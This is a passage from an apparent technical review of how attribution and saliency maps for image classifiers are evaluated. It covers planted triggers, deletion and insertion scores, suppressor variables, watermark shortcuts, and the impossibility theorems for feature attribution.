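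The black background probably explains part of the gap between methods. The four methods that failed on the simple rules do not multiply by the input, so unlike gradient times input, they can spread attribution over black pixels. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method's worst case fell far below the standard, even for the simple rules.

Some of the failures on complex rules may also come from the definition of "relevant". Take a picture with both boxes and the letter B, under the rule above. The answer is 1, and Kim and colleagues count only the boxes as relevant, because the letter has no effect while the small box is visible. To compute Shapley values, we also need the answer for pictures with neither the letter nor the small box, which the rule leaves open. If that answer is 0, averaging over the six orders gives

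letter 0.5, large box 0.5, small box 0.

The letter's share of the credit comes from partly hidden pictures in which the small box is not yet visible. A perfect estimate of the Shapley values would therefore fail the test, although it correctly measures a different quantity. That map would still mislead anyone who wants to know which objects determined the answer in this particular picture.

### Planted triggers in an ImageNet classifier

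Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) moved closer to practical debugging in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. One made the network classify a picture as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time when a smiley emoji appeared anywhere in it. They planted this fault by adding the emoji to one in every 3,000 training images and changing those images' labels. Together, the 12 faults lowered accuracy on clean images by only 2.9 points, so they would be hard to detect with an ordinary accuracy test.

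Researchers ran 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a planted patch and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. They also tested a VGG-19. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, even though every picture contained the patch. Someone looking for an unknown fault may have no picture that triggers it.

A correct map should sometimes highlight more than the patch, however. One of the planted patches, a green star, changed the prediction to "orangutan" only on pictures of wallets, so a correct map should also highlight the wallet to some extent. This is less of a concern for the emoji, which worked on any picture. The test also doesn't show whether people can discover a shortcut nobody has told them about, because it compares maps with a known position. A later section covers that question.

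### Deletion and insertion scores

Planting a feature requires retraining the network, so most comparisons of attribution methods use scores that work on any network. The two most common come from the deletion and insertion tests described in the discussion of signs. These tests remove or add pixels in order of attribution, starting with the highest. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) defines each score as the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed or added. A good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

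The two scores reward different things. For example, a picture might have four equal regions, two of them patches of snow, and a classifier might give "wolf" a probability of 1 if at least one patch is present and 0 if neither is. One map ranks both patches above the other two regions, while another ranks one patch first and the other last.

| Map | Probabilities during deletion | Deletion (lower is better) | Probabilities during insertion | Insertion (higher is better) |
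| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both patches first | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| One first, one last | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |

Insertion gives both maps the same score, because one patch is enough to restore the prediction. Deletion gives the second map a much worse score, because the prediction holds until both patches are removed. If the network needed both patches, deletion would give the maps the same score and insertion would give the second a worse one.

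Real maps show the same conflict. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) compared several maps for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, including a mask learned separately for each image, with and without a penalty that makes it smoother.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion into a blurred image | Insertion into a grey image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
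| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Learned mask, smooth | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Learned mask, no smoothing | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The mask without smoothing scores best on insertion but worst on deletion, where even a random map does better. The starting image also affects the gap between the two learned masks, which is 0.06 with a blurred image and 0.25 with a grey one.

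*Believe The HiPe* (2021) notes that researchers conventionally use a blurred image as the baseline for insertion and zeros for deletion, so the two scores differ in baseline as well as direction. As with occlusion, the probability may also fall because the image is damaged rather than because evidence is lost. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses blurred baselines to reduce this problem and warns that the scores should never replace visual assessment, which it calls the "golden standard". But the randomization tests give strong reason to doubt visual assessment too.

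Tomsett and colleagues examined whether such scores are consistent. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels wide, and compared four attribution methods and an edge detector. They replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours, starting with the most relevant pixels for one score and the least relevant for another. For a third score, they measured the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of changing that pixel alone.

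To see whether a score ranks the methods in the same way from one image to the next, they used a statistic from psychological testing:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

An α of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and an α of 0 means the rankings are random. In the study, the scores could be unreliable for individual images, the choice of replacement colour could change the results significantly, and the different scores did not measure the same thing. A method's average score on a thousand images is therefore weak evidence that its map of any one image is faithful.

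Retraining the network after removing the top-ranked pixels avoids testing it on images unlike its training data. If accuracy stays high, the removed pixels are taken to be unimportant. But *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* points out that a retrained network may switch to another feature that works equally well. A correct map of the original network would then fail the test. Retraining also evaluates an attribution method as a whole, so it cannot assess a single map.

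### Vision transformers and changed rankings

Recent comparisons on vision transformers still depend mostly on removal scores or on the outline of the object. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of each ImageNet picture one at a time, once starting with the most relevant patch and once starting with the least relevant. It then subtracted the area under the most-relevant-first curve from the area under the least-relevant-first curve. AGCAM and BiCAM are newer methods for transformers, and the paper introduced BiCAM.

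| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention rollout | 0.205 | 0.474 | 0.269 |
| LRP | 0.174 | 0.514 | 0.340 |
| AGCAM | 0.161 | 0.530 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.165 | 0.548 | 0.382 |

Attention rollout's last place is unsurprising, because it combines the attention weights of all the layers without using the logit and so gives the same map for every class. The order of the top two methods depends on whether we remove the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked patches first, and all the figures come from removing patches in only one way, by setting them to zero.

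The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues shows that changing the score can overturn an older ranking. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the object's bounding box for every image, but a random point does so 61% of the time because the boxes are large and usually central. When maps were scored by the share that fell inside the object's exact outline, VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. VarGrad works like SmoothGrad but uses the variance of the gradients across noisy copies of the image instead of their mean.

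The stability rankings changed with the architecture. Grad-CAM++ was the most stable method on ResNet-50, with a score of 0.19 (lower is better). It was the least stable on ViT-B/16, at 17.2, though a few extreme images inflate that average. A map can also be stable because it responds to very little. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its brightest point fell in the box only 64% of the time, barely more often than a random point.

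The results of the 2018 randomization tests have not held up as a general ranking of methods either. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed those tests, but plain gradients did badly on the simulated rules, and Grad-CAM highlighted cells that could not affect the output. Integrated gradients produced suspiciously similar maps for trained and random networks, yet was among the better methods on the simulated rules. Guided backpropagation did poorly on both the randomization tests and the simulated rules, although it passed Yona and Greenfeld's tests.

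A larger comparison, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (November 2026), covers 15 methods on ResNet-50 and the transformer PVT-v2-B2. Its nine scores include overlap with object outlines and the correlation between attributions and drops in output, and neither of these requires knowing how the network reached its answer.

Tests with known answers remain rarer for transformers than for convolutional networks. The red-marker experiment described earlier trained a ViT-B/16 with a planted feature, and Schwenke and Atzmueller used logical formulas to test methods for transformers on short sequences. Nishankar and colleagues list only one earlier benchmark, FunnyBirds, that compares convolutional networks with the standard vision transformer under controlled conditions. It uses synthetic images and includes none of the newer transformer designs, such as the EfficientViT models on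 which Grad-CAM failed.

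## Features that are highlighted but say nothing about the class

A map can correctly show that a classifier uses a region and still mislead readers who assume the region indicates the class. This happens with suppressors, features that are unrelated to the class but help a model remove noise. Maps can also mislead because some methods highlight whatever is bright or sharply outlined.

### A feature that contains only noise

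Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain suppressors with two features. The first is the sum of a signal s, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and some noise d. The second is the noise alone:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The features are brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain response mixed with the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. In a photograph of an animal, a translucent watermark could have the same effect as the heartbeat. A pixel on the animal would show fur plus watermark, and a pixel on a plain wall behind it would show only the watermark.

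Suppose feature x₁ is the signal s plus noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. x₂ by itself says nothing about the class, because the noise has the same distribution in both classes. But the best linear classifier gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1, because x₁ − x₂ = s, which always identifies the class. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, then x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 2, and they contribute 3 and −2 to the score.

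| Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −3 | +2 | −1 |

Gradient times input gives these contributions, as do integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with a baseline of zero. In the first row, x₂ looks like strong evidence against the class. The second row has the same class and score, but x₂ looks like evidence for the class and the only informative feature looks like evidence against it. The sign of x₂'s contribution depends entirely on the noise.

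The noise in the two features does not have to be identical. If it has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c, the best weights satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c × σ₁ / σ₂,

according to Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. In a second example from the brain-recording paper, c is −0.77 and the standard deviations are 1.01 and 0.39, so the uninformative feature gets twice the weight of the informative one. The classifier's score then has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and almost zero for x₂ alone. Looking only at the highest-ranked features is therefore no protection against suppressors.

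### Whether the model uses the noise

The classifier uses x₂ by the definition in the first section, because changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed changes the score. Haufe and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that such examples cast doubt on the notion of a model "using" a feature, since the output is statistically independent of x₂.

Both statements are true, but they concern different changes. Removing the watermark from the whole photograph changes x₁ and x₂ together and leaves the score the same, while painting over the wall pixel changes only x₂ and does change the score. Attribution methods mostly measure changes of the second kind, so they can give a high value to part of a watermark even when the whole watermark has no effect on the score.

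Deletion tests also fail to distinguish these features from informative ones. In the third row of the table, setting x₂ to zero changes the score from −1 to 1, so the classifier predicts the wrong class. A map that ranks x₂ highly will therefore do well on the test. Wilming and colleagues derive this result for a simple version of pixel deletion and conclude that a good faithfulness score does not show that the highlighted features are informative.

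### The association condition

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* proposes a minimum requirement for calling a feature important. If Xⱼ is the feature and Y is the class, then

Xⱼ is important ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are statistically dependent.

The condition only rules out treating a feature unrelated to the class as important; it doesn't require every related feature to be important. Its purpose is to prevent misreadings like the one in the blood-pressure example from the first section, where a doctor who sees "age" highlighted could wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease.

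To see which methods meet the condition, the paper trained linear classifiers on small artificial images made from a class pattern, a distracting pattern and random noise. Most of the methods it tested, which included LRP, LIME and SHAP, failed to separate the class pattern from the suppressors. Wilming and colleagues later worked through the two-feature case by hand and found that plain gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero value whenever the noise in the two features is correlated.

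The methods that gave x₂ a value of zero all use the training data as well as the model. The simplest, called Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the two-feature example, the output s covaries with x₁ but not with x₂, so their values are 1 and 0. The drawback is that a third feature that exactly copied s would also get 1, even if the model gave it no weight. The original Pattern method also produces one map for the whole model instead of one for each image, although newer versions extend it to single predictions and non-linear models.

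The version of Shapley values mentioned in the first section, which gives credit to features correlated with those the model uses, can still break the condition. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the two classes are equally common. If we know only that x₁ = 3, the expected score is 0.64. If we know only x₂, it is 0, and if we know both, it is 1. The second feature adds 0 when it comes first and 0.36 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.18, which is much closer to zero than −2 but still not zero.

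### Which purposes each view serves

The main objection to the association condition is that an attribution map should describe the model. If the classifier subtracts x₂, a map that leaves out x₂ misdescribes the calculation. Chen and colleagues, whose loan and gene examples appeared in the first section, think most applications call for an explanation of the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value as controversial.

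The condition also considers only one feature at a time, which is a weakness for images. Suppose exactly one of two neighbouring pixels is light in every picture of one class, while in the other class both are light or both are dark. If each pixel is light half the time in both classes, neither pixel alone is associated with the class, so a map that highlights either one violates the condition. Yet the two pixels together determine the class. Contrast at an edge is this kind of feature, since an animal can be lighter or darker than its background. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear cases need clearer definitions of importance.

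A map of what the model uses is the right tool for predicting how the score will change if someone alters part of the input. It suits the loan applicant, and also a developer looking for inputs the model could do without, a use that *Explainable AI needs formalization* acknowledges. Similarly, a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient only has to decode the patient's intention accurately, so it should subtract the heartbeat, whatever the weights look like.

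A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which parts of the brain carry out a function. A large weight on a sensor that records only the heartbeat could lead the surgeon to the wrong place. Someone looking for unknown signs of a disease also needs features related to the disease. Someone who wants to treat it needs to know its causes, which association alone does not establish.

Auditing a classifier for bias or shortcuts requires both kinds of information. If a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex, it may be using sex to predict performance, which could be discrimination, or removing an effect of sex from another input, which could be a correction for discrimination. Likewise, a classifier that uses a watermark is taking a shortcut if it treats the watermark as a sign of the class, but not if it only subtracts it.

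### The horse photographs

The best-known shortcut found with an attribution map is a copyright tag. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a Fisher vector classifier with a deep network on Pascal VOC 2007 (see the section on backgrounds). The two had almost the same average precision for "horse", 80% and 82%. LRP placed the network's relevance on the horse, but placed nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance in the bottom left corner, on a small copyright tag.

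Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues report in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019) that about a fifth of the horse pictures in a widely used collection of 9,963 images had such a tag, which nobody had noticed. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues. The researchers edited images to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag made this classifier much less confident of "horse" but hardly affected the network. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

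They also automated the search with a method called SpRAy, which groups the LRP maps of many images by pattern. For "horse", it found four groups: a horse with a rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other equipment. SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network that they had missed when inspecting maps by eye. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make the pictures square. This padding was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes, and changing it strongly affected the output.

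In both cases, the map helped identify a feature to test, and editing the images proved that the classifier used it. The map alone would have been enough in the horse case only if LRP highlights a tag solely when the classifier has learned to associate it with horses, though people often retell the story as if the map had been enough.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this assumption. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and put a translucent logo with text at the top of some of them. They trained small convolutional networks under three conditions:

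- Confounded: 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark.
- Balanced: half of each class had it.
- No watermark: none of the pictures had it.

Each condition had 25 networks, one for each combination of five random splits of the data and five random starting points. Clark and colleagues measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

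| Training condition | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks clearly used the watermark as a sign of "dog", because their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with either class. The balanced networks did equally well on all three test sets, so they had learned either to ignore the watermark or to cancel out its effect.

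If attribution maps show what a network has learned about the class, they should highlight the watermark much more for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones. Clark and colleagues made maps of the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using DeconvNet, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (an approximate Shapley method based on gradients) and two versions of LRP. They took absolute values and calculated

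relative importance = average attribution per watermark pixel / average attribution per pixel in the whole image.

A value of 1 means the watermark area gets no more than its share. The table gives the averages for dog pictures, and the values for cats were similar. LRP-ε is the basic rule with a small stabilising constant, and LRP-αβ uses α = 2 and β = 1.

| Method | Confounded, watermark shown | Balanced, watermark shown | No watermark in training, watermark shown | Confounded, watermark not shown |
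| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeconvNet | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 1.11 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 1.15 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 1.00 |

Every method highlighted the watermark in every condition, and most strongly for networks trained without watermarks. Across all three conditions, the watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Within the confounded and balanced conditions alone, its presence explained 61% to 70%, while the type of training explained 2% or 3%.

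The 3% figure understates the effect of training because half of the pictures in that calculation had no watermark, and training made little difference to them. The watermark raised the relative importance for LRP-αβ by 0.93 in the confounded networks and by 0.65 in the balanced ones, so the increase was 43% larger when the watermark was informative. For the other methods, it was 15% to 60% larger. Someone with only one network and one map can't see this difference. A value of 1.8 for integrated gradients could come from a network that relies on the watermark or from one that has learned to ignore it.

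The high values for the networks trained without watermarks may not be errors either. Those networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had a watermark, so the watermark affected their predictions, and a faithful map could well highlight it. Clark and colleagues tested whether attribution highlights informative features. To test whether it highlights the features each network uses, they would also have needed to measure how much adding the watermark changed each picture's score.

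### Edges, brightness and reversed colours

Clark and colleagues suggest that attribution mainly follows *salience*, meaning features of the picture itself such as brightness and sharp edges. Like Adebayo and colleagues, they compared the maps with an edge filter. Their filter sums each pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value, so the result is zero in a uniform area and large at an edge. On dog pictures, the relative importance of the watermark area under this filter rose from 1.05 without the watermark to 1.58 with it, close to the values for several attribution methods in the balanced networks.

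The watermark both brightened the picture and added edges. To separate these effects, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. The edge filter also gave the same results, because reversing the numbers only changes the sign of its output.

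Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, however, now gave the watermark area less attribution when the watermark was visible than when it was not. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks and showed no clear shift for the others. DeconvNet and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more attribution, as the edge filter did.

The reversal makes sense for methods that multiply by the input or compare it with a baseline of zero. Suppose a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and a slope of 0.5, so its contribution is 0.45. With the encoding reversed, a network that responds to light in the same way receives a value of 0.1 and has a slope of −0.5, so the contribution is −0.05. In effect, the baseline has changed from black to white, and a pale watermark is close to white. This is a problem for anyone searching for shortcuts, because the confounded networks still relied on the watermark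 while three of the five methods understated its importance.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded condition, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced condition, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded pictures scored an AUROC of 0.97 on confounded pictures but only 0.64 on balanced ones, so they depended heavily on lightness.

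Darkness was as good a clue to "animal" as brightness was to "vehicle", so a map that tracked the clue should have given lightness more attribution in both darkened and brightened pictures. Four of the five methods gave it more in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whatever the training condition. Only DeconvNet did what an informative map should, giving lightness slightly more attribution in both kinds of picture for the confounded networks and showing no difference for the others. It did not do this in the watermark experiment, so this result is not a reason to prefer it in general.

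### How far the results reach

Taking absolute values removed the sign, which could have been the most useful part. A confounded network should consistently use the watermark as evidence for "dog", whereas a suppressor's contribution can change sign with the noise, as in the two-feature example. In the randomization tests, the signs of some maps changed even when the outlines stayed the same. Signed maps might therefore have separated the confounded and balanced networks better, but the study cannot show this.

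The study also covers only five methods at their default settings, on networks with three convolutional layers and two tasks with two classes each. It does not include Grad-CAM, occlusion or vision transformers. Clark and colleagues chose default settings because users rarely have correct answers to tune a method against, and because the horse study had used the same values for LRP-αβ. This tests common practice fairly, but only weakly supports claims about attribution methods in general. They also did not measure how much attribution the cats and dogs received, and acknowledge that it could have matched or exceeded the watermark's.

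The horse photographs are evidence against the strongest version of the salience explanation. The tag was equally visible to both classifiers, but LRP highlighted it only for the Fisher vector classifier and not for the deep network, and cutting it out noticeably changed only the first classifier's map. But the two classifiers were of different types. Clark and colleagues compared networks of the same design that differed only in their training data, which is closer to the situation of a developer checking for a shortcut.

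*Feature salience* seems to have no published reply so far. Two months after it appeared, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, still listed the horse tag among the popular examples of shortcuts. They found that methods based on explanations generally corrected shortcuts better than other methods. This is weak evidence for attribution maps, because the most consistent method worked by adding altered copies of the training images. SpRAy, which depends on attribution maps, had difficulty finding the affected images when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut.

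## What can be inferred about the concept a model has learned

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "flamingo", and the attribution map covers only the bird. The classifier could be using the bird's shape, colour or feather texture, since all three are in the same place. Let p be 1 if the bird is pink and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if it has a flamingo's outline and 0 otherwise. The table gives the "flamingo" logit from three simple classifiers.

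| Formula | Ordinary flamingo | Bird covered | Flamingo painted white |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8p | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8s | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 4p + 4s | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Covering the bird lowers the logit by 8 in every row, so occlusion produces the same map for all three classifiers. The white flamingo distinguishes them because it has a flamingo's shape without the usual colour. A more accurate attribution method would still show "where" the classifier finds evidence rather than "what" it has learned, a distinction introduced in the first section. A detailed map may hint at the concept, for example by concentrating on the outline, but maps of untrained networks can trace outlines too.

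If the classifier also responds to a zoo's logo, maps of photographs without the logo will not show this. Delzer and Bender warn that maps can therefore look sensible even when a model relies on a shortcut.

### The impossibility theorem

People often use a map to predict what would happen if the image changed. They take a positive value to mean that increasing the feature would raise the score, and a value of zero to mean that changing the feature would make no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither conclusion is reliable for a group of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP.

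They treat the prediction as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the score responds to small changes in one feature from its present value. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user must choose between them from the attribution values alone, using a coin toss if necessary. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is measured for the worst case among all models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

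Someone who ignores the map and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, which add up to 1. The theorem states that for any way of deciding from the map,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

It holds under three conditions:

- The method is complete, as defined earlier, and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole model.
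- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values that the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in either of the two ways near the present value and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

An example with a single pixel shows why the theorem is true. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.5, the baseline is black (0), and we want to know how the model f behaves as brightness varies between 0.4 and 0.6. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(0.5) − f(0). The table describes four models, each of which joins the listed points with straight lines.

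| Model | f(0) | f(0.4) | f(0.5) | f(0.6) | Attribution | Effect of brightening the pixel slightly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Score rises |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | Score falls |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |

Models A and B behave in opposite ways but have the same attribution, 0. If a user who sees this value answers "falls" with probability q, the answer is right with probability q for model B and 1 − q for model A. The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user were guessing. Model D has a positive attribution even though small changes have no effect.

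These models are simple. Model A is −0.25x + 1.25 × ReLU(x − 0.4), which a network can compute with one ReLU. We can also give any local behaviour any attribution by choosing f(0) and drawing a straight line from there to f(0.4). By linearity, adding separate functions of other pixels doesn't change this pixel's attribution.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about worst cases, so it shows that a map alone can't guarantee an answer, not that every map of every trained network is useless. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. In a version of their example, the score is ax² − x, the input is x = 1, and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, but any complete method gives x a value of 0.36a − 1. If a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the slope and this value have opposite signs 31% of the time.

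They also trained networks on three standard collections of small images. They varied the brightness of individual pixels by up to 10% of its range and tested whether maps could predict the direction of the effect or identify the pixels with large effects. Integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed about as well as guessing. On data with only a few features, such as credit applications, the last three sometimes did much better. The image results are discouraging, but most people use maps to study whole regions, and the effects of single pixels are much harder to predict.

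Several kinds of inference are still possible. If the model is linear, the attributions reveal its behaviour. The plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, and would be 1 for model A and −1 for model B. Moving the baseline into the range of interest also helps. With a baseline of 0.6, the attribution is −0.1 for model A and 0.1 for model B, which shows which way each score moves. The theorem does not cover occlusion, because occlusion is not complete, but each occlusion value holds for only one replacement.

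The simplest way to learn how the score responds to a change is to make the change and run the model again. One run at a brightness of 0.6 distinguishes model A from model B. If we don't know which change matters, we can try many at random. If each try has a 10% chance of producing a noticeable difference, 22 tries have a 90% chance of finding at least one.

This takes many runs of the model if we make no assumptions about where to look. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of 10 pixels and a model whose output can't change faster than a known rate. They need about 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% probability, that changing the pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. In practice, someone who suspects a watermark can remove it and test the model with one extra run per photograph, but it is hard to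 know that the watermark is worth testing.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. They used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

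To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if it switched its prediction to the signal's class for more than 85% of these images. Normal networks switched their predictions less than 10% of the time for every signal.

The next table shows how closely maps of tagged images resembled a map that highlights only the tag. It uses a standard visual similarity score, where 1 means the images are identical.

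| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: normal | Knees: relies on tag | Knees: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

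The maps highlighted the tag both when the network relied on it and when it didn't. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the normal network. This agrees with the watermark experiment in the previous section, and here too some of the highlighting may be correct. For the blurred background, no method reliably revealed the shortcut.

Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps of the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, so the maps from those three methods did differ. They still conclude that the maps would not alert the user. That seems right, because a user with a single network has nothing to compare it with, and two normal networks might differ just as much.

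They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Shortcut, not warned | Shortcut, warned |
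| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The SmoothGrad maps made people somewhat more cautious about the flawed classifier, but not enough to reject it, even after a warning. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images, so it helps only if someone has thought of the concept. The students in the husky experiment did better with LIME, perhaps because snow is easy to recognise and they saw only ten pictures.

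Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that maps contain information about shortcuts that people fail to see. For each of three signals, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, using pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to identify which kind of network an explanation came from, and tested it on networks it had not seen.

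With heatmaps, this classifier was right 80% of the time when the signal was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 84% to 90% of the time on images from the affected class that did not contain the signal, so the shortcut had changed the maps of ordinary images too. However, the classifier had learned from 140 networks, some with and some without the same signal it had to detect. The maps therefore contain information about the shortcut, but this result does not show how to extract it when the shortcut is unknown.

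Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with the similarity score. In a test with artificial maps, pure noise scored 0.965 on a comparison where an ideal map scored 1. Differences of 0.05 or 0.1 in the earlier table are therefore hard to interpret.

### Looking at many maps together

Summarising many maps can reveal patterns that are hard to see in a single one. SpRAy, which found the copyright tag on the horse photographs, does this by grouping similar maps. Delzer and Bender tried it on nine versions of five image collections, most with only 1,000 images and a very strong shortcut, and got usable groups for five of the nine versions. In one collection, a watermark was usually bold on smiling faces and faint on others. SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 of them belonged there.

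Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to outline most groups by hand, knowing what they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have got the same results. But SpRAy also found two patterns that they had not planned. Some microscope images from one hospital, all in the same class, had a black bar across them, and portraits sorted by hair colour fell into groups by background colour. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks relied on these patterns, but an auditor would want to know about them.

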